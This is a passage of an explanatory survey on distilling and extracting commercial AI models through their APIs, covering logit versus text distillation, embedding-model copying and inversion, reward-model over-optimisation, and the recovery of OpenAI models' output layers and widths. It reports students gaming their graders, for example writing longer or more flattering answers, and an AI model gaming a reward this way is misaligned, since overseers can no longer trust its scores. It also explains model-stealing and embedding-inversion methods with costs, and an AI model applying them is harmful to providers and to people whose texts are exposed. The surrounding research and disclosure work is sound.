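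Even a close match on mathematics would not guarantee that the student can solve problems as well as the teacher, because KL divergence averages over all tokens, while a mistake at any one of a few tokens can ruin a solution. Suppose a solution has 150 tokens, ten of them decisive, and the teacher gives the right choice a probability of 0.99 at each of the ten. A student that gives those choices 0.85 and matches the teacher exactly everywhere else has an average KL divergence of only about 0.008. Yet it gets all ten right only 20% of the time, compared with 90% for the teacher.

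Conversely, simple top-k matching on Wikipedia left the student further from the teacher than training without a teacher did, yet it recovered 27.8% of the skill. In a related test, Nie and colleagues found that the student's most likely token agreed with the teacher's 81.0% of the time with this method, compared with 75.9% for the method with constraints on hidden tokens. The student gets the rest of the distribution wrong, but this doesn't affect its answer when it always writes its most likely token, as it did in the mathematics test.

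### Code, and the limits of the experiment

The pattern was different for programming. Nie and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3-0.6B on 374 short Python exercises, raising the share of test problems it solved from 2.0% to 29.0%. Students trained on the teacher's top 20 scores recovered 46.3% of that gain, those trained on its full logits recovered 44.4%, and those trained on its programs recovered 100%.

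The two logit results are effectively the same, given 200 test problems and a spread of five to eight points between seeds. Hiding most of the vocabulary therefore did not measurably reduce the student's performance here, although it had reduced it a great deal in mathematics. Nie and colleagues suggest that mathematical reasoning depends on seeing the sequence of steps, while more of the programming skill shows up in scores for the prompt alone. Two tasks are not enough to establish this, but text was the best source in both.

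The experiment is weaker evidence about log-probabilities in general than its table suggests. It compares training on scores for the questions with training on complete written answers, but a real API returns logprobs alongside the answer it writes, so a caller who collects the scores also has the text. Nie and colleagues accept this, and claim only that top-k lists are weak when the scores are for prompts.

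The models were also tiny, and the student and teacher shared a base model, which an outsider copying a commercial model can rarely arrange. The researchers also tried a larger teacher, Qwen3-1.7B, with the 0.6-billion-parameter student. They measured only how closely the student matched the teacher on Wikipedia text. Neither top-k method did better than training without a teacher, and full logits reduced the KL divergence only from 0.559 to 0.512. The researchers conclude that the results with a shared base are probably an upper limit for this kind of logit distillation.

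### Larger comparisons of logits and text

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), researchers at the chip company NVIDIA, used a teacher more than 50 times as large, Qwen3-32B. They made their students by removing parts of the teacher and retraining what was left. The task was to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event. Students learned from either logits or text, and they trained on either the label alone or the teacher's reasoning followed by the label.

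For students half the teacher's size, logits combined with written reasoning gave the most accurate classification at every amount of data. Logits for the label alone were the least reliable, and students trained on them lost more general knowledge as the training data grew. When students trained on written reasoning, both logits and text restored some of the general knowledge lost in shrinking the model. With the most data, text restored more than logits.

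This is good evidence that scores are more useful when they accompany the teacher's reasoning, but it doesn't isolate their value. The students that learned from text could change only a small set of added weights, through LoRA, while those that learned from logits could change all the weights in the main layers. The researchers also retrained the full-sized teacher to imitate itself by each method, and it scored 0.85 out of 1 with logits and 0.71 with LoRA. This gap appeared even without a smaller student, so much of the advantage of logits may come from updating more weights.

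Logits may also transmit more of a teacher's incidental habits. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) measured how strongly students picked up a behaviour that researchers had implanted in their teachers. Students that saw only text showed 77% of the effect of full distillation in a test with Qwen models and 49% in one with Llama models. Logits may therefore help someone who wants to copy the original's quirks as well as its skills more than someone who wants only the skills.

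### When the teacher scores the student's own writing

Training on a teacher's answers has a weakness that more detailed scores can't fix. The student learns to continue text the teacher wrote, but in use it must continue text it wrote itself. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher would never have made, it must continue from a kind of text that wasn't in its training data, and further mistakes become more likely.

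On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answer and the teacher score each token. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from Thinking Machines, a company that provides tools for training models, compares it to a chess coach who grades a player's every move. Ordinary distillation is more like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. Reinforcement learning is like playing alone and finding out only who won.

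The score for each token is the teacher's logprob minus the student's. In the three-token example, the untrained student would receive about +0.69 for writing A, −0.31 for B and −1.31 for C. It writes each token a third of the time, so its average score is −0.31. The average score is the negative of the KL divergence with the two models swapped, and it rises toward zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's.

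On-policy distillation can take far less computation than reinforcement learning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, after training on text from larger models. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. Distillation also increased the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 64 attempts from 90.0% to 93.3%, while reinforcement learning left that share unchanged.

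Thinking Machines obtained a similar result. Its student reached 60% on the same contest after training on 400,000 written answers, then 70% after on-policy distillation with about 77,000 more prompts. The company estimates that reaching 70% by training on written answers alone would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computing. It extrapolated this estimate from a trend line rather than completing the run, but the result is still among the best evidence that a teacher's scores can replace a great deal of text.

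The experimenters had open access to all the teachers in these tests. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's logprobs for tokens the student wrote, so an API that returns logprobs only for its own output can't provide them. An API that returns a top-k list may not include the student's token. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version that compares the two models only on the student's most likely tokens, and *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses the student's top 16. Both methods reduce computation, but they take the list from the student, whereas a commercial API lists the teacher's most likely tokens.

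### On-policy training with text alone

A student can also learn from its own writing without any logprobs if something else judges that writing. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained a second model to tell the student's answers from the teacher's, and rewarded the student for answers that looked like the teacher's. The second model kept training alongside the student. With the second model frozen, the student soon began to exploit its weaknesses by writing extremely long answers.

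The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a closed model, which supplied 200,000 answers and no scores. GPT-4o graded the students' replies to ordinary chat requests. A Qwen student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary training on the answers and 52.1 with the new method, compared with 51.7 for GPT-5-Chat. Because the student started less than two points behind its teacher, this test can't show that it became as capable. More usefully, the test again showed that closer resemblance didn't mean better answers, since the student that simply imitated the answers shared more short word sequences with GPT-5-Chat than the other student did, but scored lower.

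Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, compared text and logits with the same student, teacher and mathematics problems. In their text-only method, the teacher compares its own answers with the student's, writes a list of criteria for a good answer, and marks each of the student's attempts against that list. The student then learns from the marks by reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics contests:

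| Method | What the teacher supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | Nothing | 15.6% |
| Training on written answers | Text | 17.3% |
| Standard on-policy distillation | Logits | 32.8% |
| Improved on-policy distillation | Logits | 35.3% |
| Marks against written criteria | Text | 45.9% |
| Teacher | – | 56.5% |

Text produced both the worst and the best students, so the result depends heavily on how the student uses it. The researchers also checked how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, the marks ranked the right answer higher 90% of the time, while the teacher's likelihood did so 35% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that a teacher can assign a higher probability to a fluent but faulty argument than to a correct one in an unfamiliar style.

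Logits show how the teacher would have written an answer, while its marks draw on its ability to judge one, and mathematics suits judging because answers are clearly right or wrong. The comparison may also favor the text method, because every reinforcement-learning method used the same settings, which may not have suited them equally. Standard on-policy distillation took this student to 47.9% on AIME 2024. The larger student in the Qwen report reached 74.4%, but it had already trained on text from larger models. Thinking Machines notes that on-policy distillation mostly refines what a student can already write, so the starting point matters. Still, Hong and colleagues also used text from GPT-5.2 to raise the same student's score on AIME 2024 from 24.2% to 65.0%, so large gains are possible without the teacher's logits.

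### Incomplete reasoning followed by reinforcement learning

The written solutions in the experiment by Nie and colleagues included every step, but providers of commercial reasoning models usually hide the full reasoning trace. This should make their models' text less useful for training a student model. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found that this protection largely disappears if the student is then trained on its own attempts with reinforcement learning.

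The first experiments compared reinforcement learning with distillation using open models. On three sets of mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation from text alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. Distillation did more to increase the number of problems a student could solve at least once in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on the first attempt. It seems that the teacher's text shows the student approaches it would rarely have found, and reinforcement learning then trains it to use them reliably.

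Reinforcement learning after training on a teacher's text can make the quality of that text matter less. Javaheri and colleagues trained Llama students with 3 billion parameters on either the full reasoning traces of an open Qwen teacher or approximations of those traces. The approximations produced a weaker student at first, but after reinforcement learning the two students performed essentially the same on the harder problems. Both clearly beat a student trained with reinforcement learning but no teacher.

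The researchers then studied three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT, approximate traces available through the current APIs produced gains similar to those from the full hidden traces after reinforcement learning. The researchers had no full Gemini traces for comparison. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) had already found that hiding traces doesn't prevent useful distillation.

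A defence can also look stronger than it is if researchers test the student too early. Javaheri and colleagues tested a defence that alters a teacher's text to make it worse training material. It harmed a small student after distillation, but at low and moderate strengths the harm almost disappeared after reinforcement learning. Even the low setting reduced the teacher's performance by 10%, which would probably be too much for a commercial service.

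None of these tests measured logprobs, but they suggest why scores may matter less for reasoning than for predicting text. If a student can correct its mistakes by practising on problems with checkable answers, it needs only enough guidance to start finding solutions, not the teacher's exact probabilities. This argument doesn't extend to tone, judgement or other qualities that are hard to check automatically. The evidence is also limited to mathematics and to students with at most 3 billion parameters. Javaheri and colleagues left out the companies' most capable models because they couldn't run reinforcement learning on larger students and because of safety concerns.

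## Experiments with embeddings and reward scores

When a chat model's API withholds log-probabilities, an outsider can still learn a lot from the model's text. An embedding service returns no text, only vectors. But it returns each vector in full, whereas a top-k list omits the log-probabilities of all tokens outside the top k.

### Classifiers built on embeddings

The simplest way to adapt an embedding service is to train a small classifier on the vectors it returns. A bank that wants to find complaints among its customers' messages could label some old messages, request an embedding for each, and fit a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. If embeddings had just two numbers, "You charged me twice" might become (0.8, 0.6) and "When do you open?" might become (0.6, −0.8). With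 weights of 0 and 5, the totals are 3 and −4, so the classifier gives the first message a 95% chance of being a complaint and the second a 2% chance.

With a real embedding of 1,024 numbers, the bank fits only 1,025 values, one weight for each number plus a constant. It owns the classifier, so it can calculate exact gradients and doesn't need the estimates that prompt search relies on. The provider's model stays the same for everyone. But the classifier can only use distinctions that the embedding already contains, and the bank must still pay for an embedding of every new message.

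MTEB, a standard benchmark for embedding models, tests them partly by training simple classifiers of this kind. *Learning Task-Agnostic Representations through Multi-Teacher Distillation* (2025) compares models on eight of its tasks. Qwen3-Embedding-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, averaged 89.8%, while a model with 32 million parameters averaged 79.0%. The small model did just as well at sorting banking questions into 77 categories (86.7%, compared with 86.3%), so how much a better embedding helps depends on the task.

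### Training a copy of an embedding model

To copy the embedding service, an outsider trains a student model on pairs of texts and embeddings. The student turns each text into a vector, and training reduces the angle between that vector and the API's. If the API returned (0.6, 0.8) and the student produced (0.8, 0.6), the cosine of the angle would be 0.96, and training would push it towards 1. Each embedding gives the student a thousand or more exact values to match, whereas a sampled token is a single noisy draw. The outsider can also save the embeddings and reuse them. *TALAS* (2026) trains students from saved embeddings alone, without running the teacher model again.

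In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) copied two commercial embedding models, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Cohere's embed-english-v3.0. According to Tamber and colleagues, researchers who had copied embedding models before assumed that the outsider knew the target's architecture and training data. The copies were versions of Google's BERT, trained on about 8.7 million search queries and web passages. Tamber and colleagues estimated the API charges at $88 for OpenAI and $68 for Cohere. Training the larger version, with 340 million parameters, took 268 hours on one rented processor and cost about $198, so each copy cost less than $300 including API charges.

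They then used the copies for search. A search engine of this type embeds the query and all the documents, and returns the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's. The table shows how well the engine ranked its top ten results, on a scale from 0 to 100. "Familiar" tests used the same collection of web passages as the training data, while "unfamiliar" tests averaged 17 other collections, on subjects such as medicine and finance:

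| Model that embedded the texts | Cohere, familiar | Cohere, unfamiliar | OpenAI, familiar | OpenAI, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original for everything | 71.1 | 52.8 | 71.7 | 52.5 |
| Copy for queries, original for documents | 71.2 | 51.9 | 69.1 | 47.4 |
| Original for queries, copy for documents | 71.6 | 47.3 | 69.9 | 49.7 |
| Copy for everything | 71.8 | 47.1 | 68.8 | 46.7 |

On unfamiliar collections, both copies kept about 89% of the original's score. The Cohere copy kept 98% when it embedded only the queries. With this setup, a company that has already paid to embed its documents can search them without sending each query to the provider.

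Much less data also produced a working copy. A smaller student trained on 100,000 pairs, which would cost roughly a dollar at the same rates, scored 67.5 on the familiar tests when copying Cohere's model and 59.4 when copying OpenAI's. With all 8.7 million pairs, it scored 71.4 and 68.6. Tamber and colleagues think Cohere's model was easier to copy because it is probably based on BERT too, which they inferred from its published tokenizer. A student trained on both companies' embeddings at once averaged 57.7 on six test sets, compared with 56.7 for a copy of Cohere's model alone and 55.0 for a copy of OpenAI's.

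API charges are no barrier to copying an embedding model, but the benefit to the outsider is less clear. Tamber and colleagues note that an open model the size of their smaller student had already scored 55.1 on MTEB's search tasks, where OpenAI's model scored 55.4 and Cohere's 55.0. They also didn't train the same students on the same texts without the commercial embeddings, so their results don't show how much the embeddings added.

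A later experiment with an open teacher comes closer to doing so. In *LEAF*, Vujanic and Rückstiess (2025) trained a student with 23 million parameters to reproduce the embeddings of a model with 109 million. The student kept 96.1% of the teacher's search score, or 97.7% when the teacher embedded the documents. It also clearly beat a model of the same size that the teacher's developers had trained directly, using the teacher's training data and procedure. Vujanic and Rückstiess conclude that imitating a well-organised set of embeddings is easier for small models than developing one. Their method needs only texts and embeddings, so it would also apply to a closed model, but they didn't test one.

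Some search services return only a similarity score for each document. *What Score Distillation Transfers to Compact Dense Retrievers* (2026) examines what small models learn from such scores, using 32 candidate documents per query. When the teacher model had picked the candidates, its scores were nearly tied, and the student model gained little from them under a common training objective.

### Recovering texts and translating embeddings

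Embeddings also contain information about the texts that people submit. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) credits Song and Raghunathan with first showing that an embedding can reveal which words a text contains, though not their order. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris and colleagues reconstructed whole texts. Their method, Vec2Text, generates a guess at the text, embeds it with the same model, and repeatedly corrects it by comparing the result with the target embedding. In its best setting, it recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Morris and colleagues therefore advise treating embeddings with the same care as the original texts.

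Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, applied Vec2Text to newer commercial models. Ignoring capitalization, they recovered 47.4% of short health-related requests exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's mistral-embed. For general requests, the figures were 24.5% and 18.5%. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health requests easier to recover. These rates are well below 92%, but that doesn't show that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and only five rounds of correction.

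Vec2Text requires a separately trained model for each embedding service. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) removed that requirement and still recovered the main content of texts. Most inversion methods assume that the attacker knows which embedding model produced the vectors. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) found that an outsider can sometimes identify the model from a search system's results, without seeing any vectors or scores, if the model is one of a known set of candidates.

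Two embedding models normally give the same text unrelated vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues trained a translator between two models' embeddings without any text embedded by both models. They required that a vector translated to the second model's space and back return to its starting point, and that translated vectors be indistinguishable from the second model's own. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) translates with a linear map.

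These methods matter mainly for privacy. Recovering text helps someone who has obtained vectors of other people's texts, for instance from a stolen database, and translation could help that person read vectors from an unfamiliar model. Recovery doesn't help an outsider adapt or copy an embedding model, because the outsider chose the texts and already has them. Translation doesn't transfer the second model's skill either, because a translated vector contains no information that the original lacked.

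### What one score per answer can do

An outsider usually wants to use a reward score rather than reproduce it. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, distinguishes scalar models, which return only a number for each answer, from generative ones, which produce a written evaluation. Either kind can guide the choice between answers.

In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the outsider keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and an ideal judge would rate their true quality as shown:

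| Answer | Reward score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Second | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Third | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Fourth | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The outsider keeps the second answer. The fourth is better, but the second is still well above the average quality of 0.4. If a model answers correctly 30% of the time and the score always ranks correct answers above wrong ones, the best of four will be correct 76% of the time. The returns from sampling more answers diminish quickly. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four averages about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2.

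Best-of-n requires n answers and n scores every time someone asks a question. Reinforcement learning avoids this repeated work by using the scores to train the outsider's own model. A simple version would subtract the average score in the table, 0.4, from each score and shift the four answers' probabilities in proportion to the differences, which are −0.2, +0.7, −0.8 and +0.3. Because the outsider owns the model, it can calculate how to change the weights to produce those shifts. The grader supplies only the four scores, so its weights can stay secret. They don't change during training, and the trained model can run without the grader.

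### Over-optimising a reward

The main weakness of this approach is that selecting for high scores also selects for the grader's mistakes, which matter more as the selection gets stronger. In the best-of-four example, the chosen answer's score was 0.7 above average, but its true quality was only 0.4 above average.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large one's choices between pairs of answers. When they optimised a language model against a small reward model, the score from the large reward model rose at first and then fell, while the score from the small one kept rising.

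For best-of-n, a simple formula described the large reward model's score:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the model's usual ones. For n samples, that divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The constants α and β depend on the small reward model. For four samples, d is about 0.8. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, quality would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and would return to its starting level at d = 5, or about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

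Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops improving them.

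In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists combining several reward models as one of the usual remedies.

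Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how results improve with more preference data. They trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a 70-billion-parameter reward model, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable quality grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Over that range, the data grew 500-fold but the square root of its logarithm grew by only about 40%. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact law is uncertain, but both imply steeply diminishing returns. An outsider who imitates a closed grader would therefore get much of the benefit from a modest number of judgements and would need far more to get the rest.

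### Text-only models as graders

A chat model can also grade answers, even if its API returns only text. An outsider gives it an answer and a list of criteria, called a rubric, and asks which criteria the answer meets. If the criteria are worth 5, 3 and 2 points and the model marks the first and third as met, the score is 7 out of 10. Withholding numerical scores from the API therefore does not prevent outsiders from using a model as a source of rewards, and Anthropic has reported that outsiders used Claude in this way.

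The rubric isn't essential. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-5.2 give each answer a single overall mark instead of marking it against written criteria, their student's score on AIME 2024 still rose to 62.5%, close to the 65.0% it reached with the criteria. But criteria can separate answers more sharply. In one example, a partly correct solution and an invented one scored 0.70 and 0.55 with the overall mark, and 0.77 and 0.23 with the criteria. The gains were much smaller outside mathematics, at less than two points on tests of science, health questions and following instructions.

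Text-based grades can also be over-optimised. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The student can exploit the bias, for example by writing longer or more flattering answers if the grader favours them.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the grader's own ability matters. They trained an open model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of three leading models then checked the grades. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the student had newly satisfied according to its grader, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

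| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, most of the apparent progress late in training was therefore false. The student's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, showed the same decline, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The student with the stronger grader was still improving at the end. The most common grading mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

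Even the stronger grader didn't completely solve the problem. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained student's answers, but judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained student covered more of the rubric's points, but its answers became less accurate, concise and relevant. An outsider who uses a capable closed model as a grader still has to write criteria that capture what makes an answer good.

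### Moderation scores and copies of reward models

Unlike a reward score, a moderation score estimates how likely a text is to break a policy. A completely harmless answer can still be useless, so an outsider gains little by training a model only to lower this score. The score is more useful to outsiders training their own filter. Texts with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 would get the same label, but the scores show that only the first is close to the boundary.

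Scores also make a classifier much easier to copy than labels do, as the early experiments on Amazon and BigML showed. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper about adding noise to scores as a defence, attributes this to the similarities between categories that scores reveal. Tamber and colleagues note that early copies of BERT-based services performed nearly as well as the originals at judging sentiment and answering questions.

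Little work has been published on copying a commercial reward model through its API, possibly because strong reward models are openly available, including the 70-billion-parameter one that Aouad and colleagues used. *Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) addresses a different problem, inferring the implicit reward behind a chat model's safety training from the model's text, and notes that many rewards could explain the same text.

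However, researchers routinely train reward models on the judgements of larger language models. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to grade using 160,000 outputs of a 72-billion-parameter model, then used the smaller model for reinforcement learning. *RM-Distiller* (2026) also has the larger model rewrite the worse of two answers with as few changes as possible, which shows the reward model exactly what was wrong with it. The larger model can be closed, as in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which trained a reward model for robots on judgements from GPT-5-mini.

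These methods also work with written judgements, so numerical scores mainly reduce the number of queries needed. Scoring 100 answers to the same question ranks them all, while a grader that only picks the better of two answers would need more than 500 comparisons to rank them.

Gao and colleagues' experiments are probably the best available guide to how useful a copied reward model would be, because their small reward models were in effect copies of the large one. The copies were good enough to improve a language model, but under heavy optimisation, the original's scores for the model's answers eventually fell while the copy's kept rising. A copy that agrees with the original on ordinary answers may therefore still be a poor substitute for it in reinforcement learning.

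## What researchers extracted from commercial APIs

A student model imitates its teacher's behaviour without revealing the teacher's weights. In 2024, two research groups showed that outsiders could also use logprobs and logit bias to learn facts about the weights and architecture of commercial language models.

### The output layers of OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues used the softmax bottleneck to find a model's output layer and the length of its internal vector, known as the hidden dimension or width. The method needs the logits for every token, which commercial APIs didn't return, but the researchers combined logit bias with logprobs to get values for tokens outside the visible top few.

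The researchers first tested the idea on six open models whose widths were public, using complete lists of logits. In five cases the answer was right or off by one. The exception was GPT-2 Small, where they found a width of 757 instead of the official 768 because the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

They then tested five OpenAI models that were available in January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the output layer |
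|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini and colleagues recovered the full output layer only for Ada and Babbage, for less than $20 in total. They chose not to recover the other three in order to protect the weights. The $2,000 estimate for GPT-3.5-turbo in the paper's abstract applies to the "instruct" version. Recovering the chat version's layer would have cost about four times as much.

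The recovered weights were very close to the real ones. After the researchers aligned the coordinates, the root-mean-square error was 0.0005 for Ada and 0.0007 for Babbage. (The paper's introduction describes the error as a mean squared error of 10⁻⁴.) For comparison, randomly initialised weights had an error of about 0.02 in the tests on open models.

Logprobs made the extraction much cheaper, but they weren't essential. Carlini and colleagues could also recover logits from an API that offered logit bias and returned only text, at roughly ten times the cost. Finlayson and colleagues estimated a larger difference. For a model like GPT-3.5-turbo, they put the cost of finding the whole subspace at about $500 with the top five logprobs and about $16,000 without any. All of these methods required logit bias.

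### How the researchers disclosed the problem

Carlini and colleagues came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They had the idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of models like ChatGPT. They built a working version in November and notified the companies in December.

The researchers told every service they knew to be vulnerable about their method, along with several popular services that weren't, in case a variant worked there. Google's PaLM-2 also had a vulnerable API, but the researchers could get advance permission for only five production models, all from OpenAI. The published results therefore include no measurements of Google's models.

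After OpenAI confirmed the results, the researchers deleted all the data. They published the widths of the three older models because OpenAI had already retired those models. They withheld the widths of the GPT-3.5 models at OpenAI's request. Both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the work.

### The width of GPT-3.5-turbo

Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness and published an estimate of GPT-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 complete lists of next-token probabilities from the model. The lists seemed to contain between 4,600 and 4,650 independent directions, but the researchers estimated the width at 4,096. The API charges were less than $1,000.

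They chose the lower number for two reasons. First, developers traditionally set the width to a power of two, and 4,096 is 2¹². Second, errors in the data can only add directions. If 504 of the lists had been corrupted, for example, a model with a width of 4,096 would have appeared to have a width of 4,600.

This reading is plausible, but model widths aren't always powers of two. For example, OpenAI confirmed to Carlini and colleagues that babbage-002 has a width of 1,536. The figure of 4,096 therefore remains an educated guess, and the measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650.

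The width also roughly indicates a model's size. Most known language models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so Finlayson and colleagues thought GPT-3.5-turbo probably used a similar number for each token. Its total size could be much larger if it had a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which only part of the network is active for each token.

### The case for leaving the leak open

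Finlayson and colleagues argued that companies could treat this leak as a feature, because the subspace works as a signature that lets customers check which model they are getting. In their test, an output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70m, a small open model, fitted that checkpoint's subspace but not those of the checkpoints immediately before and after it.

An auditor who checks the API regularly could use the signature to work out what kind of change the provider has made. If the logits change but the subspace stays the same, the provider may have altered a hidden prompt or retrained some of the earlier layers. If the subspace changes too, the output layer has changed, which suggests full fine-tuning. A small change of a particular form would point to LoRA, but the researchers left designing an efficient test for this to future work.

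The signature could also expose a company that sells access to an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence, since two different models are very unlikely to share a subspace by accident. But a company could avoid a match by fine-tuning the model slightly, so the lack of one would not clear it.

Finlayson and colleagues considered the harm to providers small, because knowing a model's width doesn't improve a competitor's model and outsiders could already distil a model or try to reconstruct hidden prompts. They concluded that providers didn't need to change their APIs. Carlini and colleagues treated the same leak as a security vulnerability, partly because it might make future attacks easier.

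Later work weakened the case for exposing this much information by showing that auditors can detect changes with ordinary logprobs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a test that repeatedly sends the same very short prompt and compares the average logprobs for the first token of the reply. Averages are necessary because identical requests to the same model often return slightly different logprobs.

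The researchers made 290 altered versions of five open models and compared their test with two methods that use only text. The second column shows how often each method would give a higher change score to an altered model than to an unaltered one, where guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the cost of hourly checks for a year at their prices for GPT-4.1:

| What the method compares | Score | Cost per year |
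|---|---|---|
| Logprobs of the first token | 91.5% | $0.14 |
| Answers to 100 algebra questions | 87.8% | $332 |
| Samples of written replies | 67.0% | $146 |

The logprob test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, but LoRA fine-tuning was harder to detect. For detecting such changes, logprobs provide about as much information as text, or more, at around a thousandth of the cost. This is one of the few direct comparisons of logprobs and text on the same task.

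The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to models with open weights, where customers might expect the most stability. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers had also asked companies about earlier suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they couldn't share details, though Nebius AI said it made changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

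The providers haven't confirmed the 37, so some may be false alarms. The test also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, although any of these could affect a customer's results.

Other researchers have looked for signatures that are harder to fake. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) uses the high-dimensional ellipse on which a model's outputs lie. According to *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026), the number of API queries needed to find the ellipse grows with the cube of the model's width, which is about 69 billion for a width of 4,096. The later paper shows that a model's ranking of tokens is also a signature, and that any change to the weights alters it completely.

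### Number formats and other leaks

In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) recovered a much smaller detail, the number format a model uses, which companies rarely disclose. These formats differ in precision. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, while BF16 uses 16 and leaves larger gaps between the values it can represent.

The method works because logprobs preserve the gaps between logits. If a format could store only multiples of 0.25, a model might give three tokens logits of 2, 1.25 and 0.5. With only those three tokens, the logprobs would be about −0.528, −1.278 and −2.028. None of these is a multiple of 0.25, but the gaps between them are, which hints at the format. Real formats have unevenly spaced values, but 20 logprobs from one reply are usually enough to identify the format.

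Zhang and colleagues tested ten commercial models with 100 prompts each:

| Models | Format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo | FP32 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite | FP32 |

For every model, the method gave the same answer on at least 97% of the prompts. The companies haven't confirmed the results. If a provider's software adjusts the logits in FP32 before the softmax, the method may indicate FP32 even though the model produced them in a coarser format. The method also identifies only the format of the logits, and a model may use other formats for its weights or earlier calculations.

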